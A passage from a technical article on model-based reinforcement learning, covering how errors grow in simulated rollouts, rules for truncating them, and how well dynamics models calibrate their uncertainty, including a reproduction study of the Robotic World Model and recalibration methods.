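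How fast the error grows depends on the system. Suppose a model adds a new error of 1 millimetre to a robot's predicted position at every step, and the dynamics enlarge any existing gap by 10% per step. The gap is 16 millimetres after 10 steps and 1.2 metres after 50. If the dynamics shrink gaps by 10% per step instead, the gap never exceeds 10 millimetres. Both calculations are optimistic because they keep the new error at 1 millimetre even when the robot is far from the data.

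The small one-wheeled robot that learned to race is closer to the unstable case. *Learning to Race in Minutes* (Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe, 2026) reports that small differences in its motor commands rapidly lead to qualitatively different behaviour, especially once the wheel starts to slip. The robot also has to plan many steps ahead to follow the track, so very short rollouts are not an attractive way to limit error growth.

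### Short rollouts and long ones

A planner that stops after $H$ steps usually fills in the rest of the return with a learned value function $v$:

$$\hat{V}_H(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H v(s_H)\right]$$

Errors in the dynamics model affect the simulated rewards, and errors in $v$ affect the end value. As the rollout gets longer, the end value counts for less and the model accounts for a larger share of the error. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the end value has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. If the model's one-step error is 0.01 and rewards are at most 1, truncating Lobel and Parr's sum at the rollout's length gives an upper bound on the total error in the simulated rewards of 0.4 over 10 steps and 19.9 over 100.

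Suppose the real machine has $p = 0.98$ and is worth 33.6, the model has $p = 0.97$, and the learned end value of a running machine is 20 too high. Rollouts of 5 steps give an estimate of 48.4, rollouts of 20 steps give 37.8, and rollouts of 64 steps give 27.3, which is close to the incorrect value of 25.2 implied by the model. The two errors cancel at around 30 steps, but finding that length requires knowing the true value.

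The choice of rollout length matters even with a perfect model. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave existing offline algorithms the true dynamics in place of a learned model, and the algorithms failed completely on most of the benchmark environments.

Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the value estimates used at the end of rollouts. Offline algorithms start short rollouts from recorded states, so some states may be reachable only at a rollout's last step, whatever the policy. The algorithm uses the values of these "edge-of-reach" states as targets but never updates them. Some of these values are too high by chance, so the policy learns to reach those states, and the error spreads to other states. In one walking task, the value estimates grew so large that only rewards of around $10^8$ would have justified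 them, but the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10.

The usual penalties for model uncertainty vanish when the model is perfect, along with any protection they gave. Sims and colleagues conclude that these penalties mostly compensated for bad value estimates at the end of rollouts, and only secondarily for model errors. Their method instead makes the value function pessimistic, and it still works with the true dynamics.

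### Infoprop

Instead of fixing the length in advance, an algorithm can stop each rollout when the model becomes unreliable. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this with Infoprop, which also changes how the rollout moves. For one state variable and an ensemble of $B$ members, each step works as follows:

1. Each member $b$ predicts a mean $\mu_b$ and a noise variance $\sigma_b^2$.
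2. Infoprop combines the predictions into one estimate of the environment's own distribution, giving more weight to members that predict less noise:
$$\bar\sigma^2 = \left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_b \frac{1}{\sigma_b^2}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \bar\mu = \bar\sigma^2\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_b\frac{\mu_b}{\sigma_b^2}$$
3. The disagreement between members gives the epistemic variance, $\delta^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b(\mu_b - \bar\mu)^2$.
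4. A randomly chosen member produces a sample $\hat{s}$, which contains both the noise and the disagreement.
5. Infoprop treats $\hat{s}$ as a corrupted reading of the real next state and corrects it. With $\kappa = \bar\sigma^2/(\bar\sigma^2 + \delta^2)$, it draws the next state from a normal distribution with mean $\bar\mu + \kappa(\hat{s} - \bar\mu)$ and variance $(1-\kappa)\bar\sigma^2$.
6. The entropy of that normal distribution, a measure in bits of how uncertain the state still is once $\hat{s}$ is known, counts as the information lost in this step.

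Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the members' means differ with a standard deviation of 0.3. Samples from randomly chosen members then have a standard deviation of 0.5. Here $\kappa$ is 0.64, so the corrected mean has a standard deviation of 0.32, and the last draw adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.24. Combined, they have a standard deviation of 0.4, the same as the environment's noise. If the members agree exactly, $\kappa$ is 1, the sample determines the state, and the step loses no information.

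Infoprop uses two rules to stop a rollout. The first ends it if a single step loses more information than a set threshold, which detects when the rollout enters an unfamiliar region of the state space. The second ends it if the total loss so far exceeds another threshold, which detects many small losses adding up. Both thresholds come from the model's one-step losses on recorded transitions. The first is the 99th percentile of those losses, and the second is 100 times their 1st percentile. Infoprop applies the rules to each state variable separately and stops the rollout when any variable crosses either of its thresholds.

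The loss has a ceiling, because $(1-\kappa)\bar\sigma^2$ is always smaller than the noise variance $\bar\sigma^2$. In the example above, a disagreement of 40 would give a loss hardly larger than a disagreement of 4. The first rule can therefore detect that the members disagree by more than the noise, but not by how much. Infoprop also assumes that the combined prediction is unbiased wherever the rollout continues. For the boat in the unknown current, if both members predict the same tiny noise, the combined prediction leaves the boat at the start, a position that has almost no probability under either member.

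Frauenknecht and colleagues used Infoprop rollouts to train a model-free learner on simulated robots, with five random seeds per task. On most tasks it learned as well as or better than MACURA, an earlier method of theirs that also adapts rollout length but caps it at 10 steps. It was clearly better than MBPO, which sets rollout length by a fixed schedule. Infoprop's rollouts were much longer than those of either method on every task in the main comparison except a four-legged "ant". On the one-legged hopper, Infoprop rollouts of up to 100 steps stayed close to the distribution of real states, while MBPO's had spread widely after 11 steps. This comparison covers individual state variables and does not measure errors in predicted returns.

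Cleaner data did not always make learning more stable. On a humanoid robot, learning became unstable even though the simulated states still matched the real ones. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the value networks overfitted. On the hopper, lowering the first threshold from the 99th to the 97th percentile gave the cleanest data but unstable returns, while a looser threshold made learning more stable.

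The racing robot also used Infoprop. It began with one minute of data from a person steering an existing controller by joystick, completed its first lap after six minutes of driving, and reached its best performance after eleven. By then it averaged 0.5 metres per second, against 0.15 for the joystick-driven controller, and used slip to take fast corners. This is impressive for a robot that falls over so easily, but it comes from a single training run, and the joystick-driven controller was not designed for racing. Subhasish and colleagues did not repeat the run with another rollout method, so the result does not show how much the stopping rules contributed.

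A smaller experiment in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) isolates the effect of stopping rollouts early. It adds planning to a policy already trained with MBPO, and stops a rollout when any two ensemble members' predictions differ by more than a threshold. On a simulated reaching task, the planner without this rule did worse than the original policy.

### NEUBAY

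*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* presents an algorithm called NEUBAY, which removes the usual penalties for uncertainty and relies on long rollouts to keep values realistic. It trains 100 dynamics networks, picks one for each rollout and keeps it throughout. Each rollout starts from a recorded history, and both the policy and the value network have a memory of what has happened so far, so the agent can adapt to the environment it finds itself in. (A two-armed bandit example motivates the preference for such an agent over a cautious one.)

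NEUBAY stops a rollout based on uncertainty rather than at a fixed horizon. At each step it computes the standard deviation of the 100 mean predictions, and it stops if this exceeds a chosen quantile of the standard deviations over the dataset. By default the quantile is 100%, so a rollout continues until its uncertainty is higher than at any transition in the dataset. In 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

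Rollouts of this length need a model whose predicted states don't diverge. In one test without layer normalisation, which rescales the network's hidden features at every step, the predicted states began to diverge after about 10 steps. Layer normalisation puts a fixed upper limit on the size of each predicted change, so the state can drift at most in proportion to the number of steps. This prevents absurd predictions, but they can still be inaccurate.

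Tighter thresholds shortened the rollouts and lowered the scores sharply. The averages below use the same scale as the earlier D4RL scores.

| Quantile for stopping | D4RL, 12 walking and running datasets | NeoRL, 9 walking and running datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 99.9% | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| 99% | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| 90% | 22.5 | 16.7 |

At the 90% threshold, scores fell to 5 or less on 16 datasets, and the estimated values were far above what the policies achieved. Longer rollouts reduced this overestimation because they gave less weight to the end value, which was more biased than the simulated rewards. The experiment kept settings tuned for the 100% threshold, which puts tighter thresholds at a disadvantage, but poor tuning alone is unlikely to explain so many collapses. This is the pattern expected from the edge-of-reach problem. The finding applies only to agents without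 penalties, since many cautious algorithms do well with short rollouts.

NEUBAY had the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, and 3 of those leads were statistically significant. The best competitor had a higher average in all four groups of tasks, with 83.6 against NEUBAY's 80.1 in D4RL's walking and running tasks and 64.9 against 28.8 in mazes. NEUBAY did best on poor or varied data and was weaker on narrow data from a competent policy. On one narrow hopper dataset, adding a penalty raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8. Two of its settings were also chosen separately for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which is common in benchmarks but impossible for someone who has only the dataset.

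### Truncation during model training and soft truncation

A stopping rule can also help train the dynamics model. Training on multi-step predictions makes a model more robust to its own errors, but early in training the later steps of a long rollout are mostly noise. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, let rollouts grow longer as the model improves. After a warm-up, they measure the disagreement among five prediction heads two steps ahead. Each training rollout then runs for at least 4 steps and stops once the average disagreement reaches that level, or after 32 steps. The table shows prediction errors on a simulated four-legged robot, averaged over three seeds.

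| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Simulated steps used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| 8 steps after warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Adaptive | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The adaptive rule used 72% fewer simulated steps than the fixed length of 32 and gave the lowest error over 160 steps. Training on 8 steps gave a lower error over 32 steps, so low error at that range did not reliably predict low error over 160. The five heads share most of their network, and their disagreement may not reveal errors they have in common. This matters less for stopping a rollout than for forecasting, because a badly timed stop only makes training less efficient.

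*ELVIS* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hard stop with a gradual one, for robots that see through a camera. At every simulated step, the planner mixes the learned value of the next state with the return from looking further ahead. It gives the learned value more weight when the mean of several value networks plus a multiple of their standard deviation is high. ELVIS did better than two strong competitors across 14 simulated tasks. The rule is odd as an uncertainty estimate, though, because the planner relies more on the networks' average when their estimates differ more.

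### What truncation does to long-run uncertainty

Suppose an agent estimates the value distribution of the unrepaired machine. It correctly simulates each make separately, but stops after $H$ steps and gives every machine still running the same end value, 21.4, which is the mean of the value distribution. The results depend heavily on $H$.

| Steps simulated | Weak make | Sturdy make | Standard deviation |
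|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 21.7 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 23.1 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 10.4 | 26.9 | 8.3 |
| 64 | 9.2 | 31.8 | 11.3 |
| No limit | 9.2 | 33.6 | 12.2 |

A shared end value removes the differences between environments that would have appeared after the rollout stopped. With 5 steps, it removes more than two thirds of the standard deviation, even though both models are exactly right about their own make. It also lowers the average, which at 20 steps is 18.6 instead of 21.4, because a machine that is still running by then is probably sturdy and worth more than 21.4. NEUBAY's value network could learn from the history it receives that such a machine is worth more, but it outputs only an average over the ensemble, not the spread.

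Giving each ensemble member its own end value, learned only from that member's rollouts, solves the problem in principle. The sturdy make then gets an end value of 33.6, and the estimate is right at any rollout length. QU-SAC trains its critics this way. But the spread between the critics then includes their training errors, and edge-of-reach states can make those errors large even when all the dynamics models are perfect and identical.

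Stopping rollouts when uncertainty is high introduces a selection effect. Suppose a delivery robot knows one side of a river well but has never crossed the bridge. Its rollouts all agree up to the bridge, stop there because the ensemble members disagree about what follows, and receive the same end value. The predicted returns therefore have almost no spread, even though the robot may well fall into the river. A threshold on one-step uncertainty can also fail to stop a rollout that should be stopped. The two makes of machine differ by only 0.08 in their chance of surviving the next step, and this difference never grows, so a threshold above 0.08 lets the rollout continue while uncertainty about the value grows to 12.2.

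Infoprop's second rule does respond to accumulated error, but its rollouts cannot supply the value distribution either. They follow one combined model, from which Infoprop deliberately removes the disagreement between the individual models. This is a sensible way to make training data that resemble the real environment, but it leaves no set of different environments in which to evaluate the policy.

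One safe option is to treat the value at the end of the rollout as unknown and report an interval as wide as the largest possible truncation error, $\gamma^H r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, the width is still 53 after 64 steps, so the interval is informative only for long rollouts. A safety-focused agent can use just the lower end. In their 2026 overview, Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a safety filter that counts leaving the model's reliable region as a failure, and report that it reduced failures a hundredfold compared with methods that only limit the expected number of failures. Such a filter would keep the delivery robot off the bridge until there were data about it.

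## Calibration of the dynamics model's predictions

A rule that stops rollouts when ensemble members disagree too much depends only on which predictions are worse than others. NEUBAY's threshold is a quantile of the disagreement in its dataset, so the rollouts would stop at the same steps if every disagreement were ten times too small. The width of an interval for a predicted state, however, has to match the size of the errors that occur. Any error in the scale of the model uncertainty also carries over to the variance of a policy's value.

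### Coverage, sharpness and ranking

A dynamics model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the frequencies with which the predicted events occur. For a continuous state variable, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, express this with quantiles. If $F_{s,a}$ is the predicted cumulative distribution of the next state, the model is calibrated when

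$$\Pr\left(S' \le F^{-1}_{S,A}(p)\right) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

If a dynamics model is calibrated, real next states fall below its predicted 10% quantile 10% of the time, and the same holds for every other quantile. This probability is an average over the states $S$ and actions $A$ at which someone checks the model, so a model can be calibrated on the states and actions that one policy visits but not on those that another visits.

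Coverage is the corresponding check on intervals. With predictions $\hat{s}_n$, stated standard deviations $\sigma_n$ and real outcomes $s_n$, the coverage at $k$ standard deviations is

$$C_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{|s_n - \hat{s}_n| \le k\sigma_n\right\}$$

If the errors are normal and the model is calibrated, $C_1$ is about 68% and $C_2$ about 95%.

Suppose two models each predict a robot's position six times and make identical errors, but state different standard deviations. All figures are in centimetres.

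| Actual error | Model A's standard deviation | Inside? | Model B's standard deviation | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.6 | No | 5 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.7 | No | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.1 | No | 5 | Yes |
| 6 | 1.6 | No | 5 | No |
| 9 | 2.0 | No | 5 | No |
| **Coverage** | | 1 of 6 | | 4 of 6 |

Model B has about the right coverage, but the widths of its intervals don't show which predictions are bad. Model A's intervals are far too narrow, but their widths rank its errors in the right order. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists and ignores the sizes of the numbers, is 1 for model A. Multiplying model A's standard deviations by 4 raises its coverage to 4 of 6, and its intervals are still narrower on average than model B's. No multiplier could make model B's intervals rank its errors. A wrong scale is therefore easier to fix than a wrong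 ranking, provided that the same multiplier works everywhere.

A useful forecast needs sharpness as well as good coverage. Sharpness means giving probabilities close to 0 or 1, or narrow intervals, where the evidence allows. In the workshop, where a working machine breaks overnight with probability 1/8 and a broken one is repaired with probability 1/4, the machine works on two thirds of days in the long run. Someone who forecast a 2/3 chance of a working machine every morning, without looking at it, would be perfectly calibrated but not sharp.

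To check predictions many steps ahead, one starts the model at a recorded state, feeds it the recorded actions, and compares the spread of its predictions after $h$ steps with the state actually recorded then. A model that is well calibrated one step ahead may be poorly calibrated 100 steps ahead. For the boat in the unknown current, redrawing the ensemble member at every step gives the right spread after one step but only a tenth of the right spread after 100.

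A Bayesian posterior should give the right coverage on average over the environments to which it assigns probability, but a test usually takes place in only one. If the real current is 1.5 posterior standard deviations stronger than expected, even a perfect posterior's one-sigma intervals for the boat's position will miss at every step. Moderately low coverage in one environment could therefore be bad luck, but errors many times larger than the stated spread are much harder to explain that way.

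### The Robotic World Model

Li, Krause and Hutter's Robotic World Model (RWM), published in 2025, is a recurrent neural network that simulates a four-legged robot. It predicts 45 state variables, such as joint positions and velocities, 50 times per simulated second. A follow-up, RWM-U, adds an ensemble of five predictors and penalizes the reward according to their disagreement when training a policy. Li, Krause and Hutter describe the disagreement as a trust metric that follows the prediction error, and later added that the uncertainty is "effectively propagated over long horizons", but they do not claim calibrated intervals.

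In November 2026 Joyjeet Singh published *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, which reproduces the dynamics model and tests its uncertainty. He rebuilt the model from the papers and the released code, and confirmed before any training that its losses and gradients matched the released ones exactly. The released dataset has ten 20-second episodes, which yield 20 separate trajectories of 400 steps. The model reads the first 32 steps of each trajectory, then predicts up to 368 more from its own output.

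RWM trains its network on the network's own rollouts. One-step training always starts from a real state, so, as Brunzema and colleagues point out, it never exposes a model to its own accumulated errors. RWM's central claim about rollout training held up when Singh trained both versions five times, holding out two different episodes each time. Over 368 steps, the error on the held-out episodes was 5.9 times as large with one-step training as with rollout training, and rollout training had the lower error on all ten. One-step training was slightly better at predicting a single step, at least on short stretches of data.

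RWM-U's disagreement also ranked the errors well. Over the first 100 steps, its rank correlation with the total error was 0.90. A step counter would achieve part of that correlation, since errors tend to grow with time, but disagreement did better than the counter at every horizon from 8 steps on. It also did better than the size of the model's predicted state change, another signal that needs no extra computation. On 70 shorter stretches of data, the ordinary correlation with the error was 0.68 for disagreement and 0.40 for the predicted change.

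Disagreement was better at identifying bad rollouts than bad moments within a rollout. Over 368 steps, its ordinary correlation with the error fell from 0.61 to 0.42 after Singh removed the average differences between rollouts and between time steps. Over 8 or 32 steps, he could not establish any correlation after removing these differences. Disagreement should therefore be less useful for deciding when to stop a short rollout than the figure of 0.90 suggests.

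The prediction intervals were much too narrow. Over 100-step rollouts, the length RWM-U itself uses, only 4.6% of errors were within one standard deviation and 9.3% within two. The 4.6% covers 90,000 errors (20 trajectories, 100 steps and 45 variables), but errors in the same trajectory are correlated, so the effective sample size is closer to 20 than to 90,000. Resampling whole trajectories gives a 95% interval of 4.1% to 5.1% for this figure.

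The table gives the one-sigma coverage for the released model and for two kinds of ensemble that Singh trained himself. Each row includes all steps up to the stated horizon. The released model's figures come from 20 trajectories, and the ensembles' figures come from only four, which were not in their training data.

| Steps ahead | Released model, shared layers | Retrained, shared layers | Retrained, separate networks |
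|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 10.0% | 14.1% | 22.6% |
| 32 | 7.0% | 10.8% | 17.9% |
| 100 | 4.6% | 8.2% | 15.3% |
| 368 | 3.6% | 6.3% | 15.0% |

Even one step ahead, the released model's average error was 8.3 times its average spread, whereas a calibrated normal forecast would give a ratio of 0.8. Bad luck in a single environment is not a plausible explanation for a mismatch this large. The mismatch was similar across the 45 variables, so a few faulty sensors could not account for it.

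### Why the members disagreed too little

RWM-U's five members share one recurrent network and differ only in small output layers, or heads, so each member has 89% of its parameters in common with the others. The heads all receive the same features, so their disagreement cannot reflect anything those features leave out.

To measure the effect of sharing layers, Singh trained five complete networks from different starting weights. This reduced the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps from 10.5 to 5.2. About 70% of the improvement came from a larger spread and the rest from more accurate predictions. The separate networks also had 3.5 times as many parameters and saw the data in a different order, so sharing layers may not be responsible for the whole difference. When the networks were matched in size, the gain was too small to establish with four trajectories.

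At every step of a rollout, the released code averages the ensemble's five predictions and gives this average to all the members as their next input. The spread at step 100 therefore measures how much the members disagree about one step from a common state, not how far apart their own trajectories would have been. This matters more at long horizons. On four of the trajectories, the released model's spread grew 1.6-fold between horizons of 1 and 368 steps, while its error grew 13-fold.

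When each member instead followed its own predictions, the released model's coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. This closed about three quarters of the gap between spread and error on a logarithmic scale. On 20 trajectories from held-out episodes, the retrained ensembles reached 42% coverage with shared layers and 48% with three separate networks. Singh did not test the rollouts that RWM-U uses to train policies, in which each simulated environment follows a single member.

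Neither cause fully explains the shortfall at one step, where errors have not yet accumulated and even the intervals from separate networks covered only 50% of outcomes. Part of the one-step error may come from noise or from a flaw common to every network of this design, and disagreement between ensemble members measures neither. A forecast interval should also include the noise, so the model needs a sensible estimate of it.

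### A loss that removes the variance

Each member of the RWM-U ensemble predicts a variance as well as a mean. For one-step predictions, the released model's average error was 1,827 times the average standard deviation given by these variances. The RWM-U paper interprets the low variance as a sign that the environment has little randomness, but Singh traced it to the loss function.

The code draws a sample from the predicted normal distribution and penalises its squared distance from the real next state $y$. If the prediction has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected loss is

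$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\mu + \sigma\epsilon - y)^2\right] = (\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

This is smallest at $\sigma = 0$, no matter how noisy the environment is. The likelihood loss that Chua and colleagues use does not have this flaw.

Singh checked the argument on artificial data whose noise level varied 25-fold. When the model was trained with the released loss, its predicted standard deviation was 22 times too small and nearly constant. When the model was trained with the likelihood, the predicted standard deviation was typically at the right level but still captured only a small part of the variation in noise.

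The training loss of Brunzema and colleagues resists this collapse in another way. They use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which for a predicted distribution $Q$ is

$$\text{CRPS}(Q, y) = \mathbb{E}\,|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|X - X'|$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $Q$. The subtracted term rewards spread, while the other term penalises too much of it. Suppose the real noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the predicted mean is right. Predicted standard deviations of 0, 1 and 2 then have expected scores of 0.80, 0.56 and 0.66, so the correct value wins. The squared error of a sample gives 1, 2 and 5.

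The collapsed variance did not cause the 4.6% coverage, because RWM-U discards each member's own variance and Singh measured coverage with the disagreement alone. Training five separate networks with the likelihood instead barely changed the coverage at 100 steps, which was 15.5% compared with 15.3%. But because of the collapse, adding the members' own variances to the disagreement would hardly widen the intervals. The training mistake seems to be rare. Of ten public code repositories with the same kind of variance output, Singh found one that trains it this way, and only as an option.

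All these measurements come from one dataset and cover one robot with one gait on flat ground. Nobody recorded which data the released model was trained on, so the test episodes may have been included. If so, the 4.6% could be too favourable, because the retrained ensembles' ratio of error to spread at 100 steps was about a third lower on training episodes than on held-out ones.

Singh trained no policy, so it is unknown how much the narrow intervals harm RWM-U's policies. The harm may be small, because the weight on a reward penalty can compensate for a constant error in scale, and correcting the disagreement separately at each horizon did not change the ranking of the total penalties.

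### How the propagation rules compare

*HopCast* compares several ways of moving an ensemble forward on five systems of differential equations, among them a predator-prey model and the chaotic Lorenz system. Each system has three levels of measurement noise, which makes 15 tests. The measure is the calibration error

$$\text{CE} = \sum_{i=1}^{9}\left(\hat{p}_i - p_i\right)^2$$

where $p_i$ runs from 10% to 90% and $\hat{p}_i$ is the share of outcomes inside the interval that should contain $p_i$ of them. The last column of the table converts the average into a typical gap in percentage points, $\sqrt{\text{CE}/9}$.

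| Method | Average interval width | Calibration error | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment matching | 3.63 | 0.68 | 27 points |
| Expectation | 7.56 | 0.21 | 15 points |
| Trajectory sampling | 11.48 | 0.075 | 9 points |
| HopCast | 9.03 | 0.046 | 7 points |

Chua and colleagues compared moment matching with trajectory sampling (using fixed members). The expectation method rolls each member forward using its own mean prediction, without its predicted noise.

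Moment matching gave intervals that were much too narrow. (*HopCast* calls them "conservative", which usually means too wide.) This can happen when errors that should build up in one direction partly cancel, as they did for the boat. Deisenroth and colleagues found that PILCO's intervals tended to be too wide, but its exact calculation with a Gaussian process need not behave like an ensemble.

The results vary a good deal around these averages. Moment matching did much better with heavy measurement noise. In the Lorenz system with the least noise, the expectation method was almost perfectly calibrated, with an error of 0.002, while trajectory sampling had wider intervals, probably too wide, and an error of 0.16. The average widths are also a poor guide to most of the systems, because the Lorenz system has much larger values than the others and accounts for about 80% of HopCast's average.

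HopCast predicts the trajectory with a single network and does not propagate uncertainty. A second network looks up the errors that the first made in similar situations, judged by the starting state, the current state and the time step. It samples 1,000 errors from a memory of 2,000, and their quantiles give the interval. The interval can therefore narrow again later in a rollout if past errors were small at that point. HopCast had the lowest calibration error on average, but its developers used the calibration curve to tune by hand a setting that controls the width of its intervals. They also tuned the ensembles, but only by changing the number of members, and adding members eventually stops widening the intervals.

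None of the 15 tests involves an agent choosing actions. In separate tests on four control tasks, HopCast replaced the ensemble in the PETS planner. It scored about the same as trajectory sampling on all four, for example 7,170 against 7,100 on the half-cheetah.

### Recalibrating the predictions

Instead of changing how a model is built, one can correct its probabilities afterwards. In 2019, Malik and colleagues added such a step to model-based reinforcement learning:

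1. Set aside some of the recorded transitions and train the dynamics model on the rest.
2. For each transition set aside, compute $u_t = F_{s_t,a_t}(s_{t+1})$, the probability the model gave to a next state no higher than the real one.
3. For each probability $p$, find the share of the $u_t$ that are at most $p$.
4. Fit an increasing function $R$ that maps each $p$ to this share, and replace $F$ with $R \circ F$.

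For example, if 10% of real states fall below the predicted 2% quantile, $R$ maps 0.02 to 0.10, and the old 2% quantile becomes the new 10% quantile. The agent repeats all the steps each time it collects new data. For robots, the method corrects each state variable separately.

One test used sales records from a supermarket chain in Ecuador. An agent placed orders for 100 perishable products and was penalized for each unit wasted and each unit it failed to supply. With the original model, the agent ordered too little, wasting 3,148 units and falling short by 17,358. With the recalibrated model, it wasted 7,466 and fell short by 9,327, which reduced the total by 18% (14% in the paper's text, which does not match its table). On the half-cheetah task, recalibration roughly halved the data needed to reach near-optimal performance.

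Malik and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model gives the correct value for a policy, averaged over the states that the policy visits in the long run. The values of individual states can still be wrong. The person who forecasts a 2/3 chance of a working machine every morning is calibrated, but these forecasts imply values of 3.67 for a working machine and 2.67 for a broken one, while the true values are 4 and 2. Both pairs average 3.33 over the long run, as the theorem guarantees. An owner deciding what to pay for a working machine needs the value of that state, not the average.

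Correcting one-step predictions also cannot fix how errors build up over many steps. In the boat example, the two ensemble members already have the right spread at one step, so a one-step correction would not change them, and redrawing the member at each step would still understate the spread at later steps.

A single multiplier could not correct RWM-U at every horizon, because the factor needed to restore one-sigma coverage was 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368. Singh therefore fitted one multiplier per horizon on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth, repeating this with each of the ten held out in turn. The table gives the resulting coverage for the released model.

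| Steps ahead | One sigma, uncorrected | One sigma, one-step multiplier throughout | One sigma, multiplier per horizon | Two sigma, multiplier per horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 69% | 69% | 86% |
| 8 | 10% | 51% | 68% | 85% |
| 32 | 7% | 37% | 68% | 85% |
| 100 | 5% | 27% | 68% | 84% |
| 368 | 4% | 21% | 68% | 84% |

The separate multipliers restored one-sigma coverage at every horizon, but two-sigma coverage stayed well below 95%. At 100 steps, about 16% of errors fell outside the two-sigma interval, instead of the expected 5%. The errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, and a multiplier changes only the width of the predicted distribution. The adjusted predictions would still underestimate how often the robot might end up somewhere dangerous.

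The correction was less reliable on episodes that the dynamics model had not seen. For the retrained ensembles, coverage at 100 steps averaged 67%, but this combines cases where coverage was much too high with cases where it was much too low. Of 180 combinations of multiplier, held-out data and horizon, only 72 had coverage within ten percentage points of the target. Multipliers fitted to one model did not work for another, so anyone who retrains a dynamics model has to refit them.

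### When the policy visits other states

Recalibration uses data from an earlier policy. Suppose a robot's model gives a standard deviation of 1 centimetre for every prediction, but the real errors have a standard deviation of 2 centimetres on paving and 10 on gravel. The old policy spends 95% of its time on paving, so multiplying the model's standard deviation by about 2.1 makes its one-standard-deviation intervals cover 68% of the outcomes in that policy's data. A new policy for the same robot and model takes a short cut and spends half its time on gravel. Overall coverage drops to 44%, with 17% coverage on gravel.

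A multiplier still works after a change of policy if the stated standard deviations are already in the right proportions to one another. If the model had stated 1 centimetre on paving and 5 on gravel, a multiplier of 2 would have worked for any mixture of the two. A model that stated 1 and 1.5 would also have ranked the surfaces correctly, but no single multiplier would have corrected both values. RWM-U needs different multipliers for different horizons and models, even on data from a single policy, which suggests that its stated standard deviations are not in the right proportions.

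Split conformal prediction, the statistical method that Singh's correction resembles, has a finite-sample guarantee. With nine calibration episodes, the expected coverage on a new episode is between the target and ten percentage points above it. But the guarantee requires the new episode to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information, and an episode from a different policy generally doesn't meet this condition. HopCast's memory of past errors has the same weakness, because it can only return errors from recorded situations.

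The theorem of Malik and colleagues likewise requires calibration on the states that the evaluated policy visits. Their agent comes close to this by collecting new data and refitting $R$ after every round, though the data always comes from earlier policies. Offline reinforcement learning can't do this because it collects no new data.

The new states are also not a random sample of unfamiliar ones. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety risks, notes that the planner's search determines which parts of the learned dynamics matter most. Because of model exploitation, the model's errors may be larger on the trajectories the planner selects than on typical trajectories with the same stated uncertainty.

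We cannot tell from RWM's dataset how serious this is. All its actions come from one policy, so it has no recorded outcomes for checking predictions about actions that policy would not take. When Singh gave his rollout-trained model the actions from a different trajectory, its error over eight steps more than tripled. This shows that the model's predictions depend on the actions, but it does not show that they are correct for unfamiliar ones. The rank correlation of 0.90 comes from the same policy's actions, so the ranking would also need checking under a new policy.

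## Calibration of forecasts of a policy's return

A dynamics model could pass every test of its one-step predictions, even in the states that a new policy visits, and still forecast that policy's return badly. Errors that repeat matter most over the long run, and testing steps one at a time cannot show whether errors repeat.

### What one-step tests miss

One buyer of the unrepaired machine is certain that it keeps running with probability 0.94 at each step. Another thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.90 or 0.98. Both give a new machine a 94% chance of surviving its first step. If the probability is 0.90 for half of all new machines and 0.98 for the other half, 94% survive that step, so both buyers' forecasts of it are perfectly calibrated. But the certain buyer's distribution over the machine's value has a mean of 14.4 and a standard deviation of 0, while the unsure buyer's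 has a mean of 21.4 and a standard deviation of 12.2.

The means differ because, as Luis and colleagues point out, transition probabilities and the next state's value are generally correlated under the posterior. Averaging the machine's Bellman equation over the two makes gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V] = 1 + 0.99\left(\mathbb{E}[p]\,\mathbb{E}[V] + \operatorname{Cov}(p, V)\right)$$

The covariance is only $0.04 \times 12.2 = 0.49$, but it enters at every step and raises the mean value from 14.4 to 21.4. A one-step test checks only $\mathbb{E}[p]$ in this equation.

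The buyers differ in their joint predictive distributions, which give the probability of a whole sequence of outcomes. The certain buyer gives a new machine a 4.5% chance of surviving 50 steps, and the unsure buyer gives it 18%, which is correct. Forecasting a return requires a joint distribution because a return depends on a whole sequence. The value distribution requires joint predictions about many trajectories in the same environment, such as a prediction of the average return of a thousand machines from one maker.

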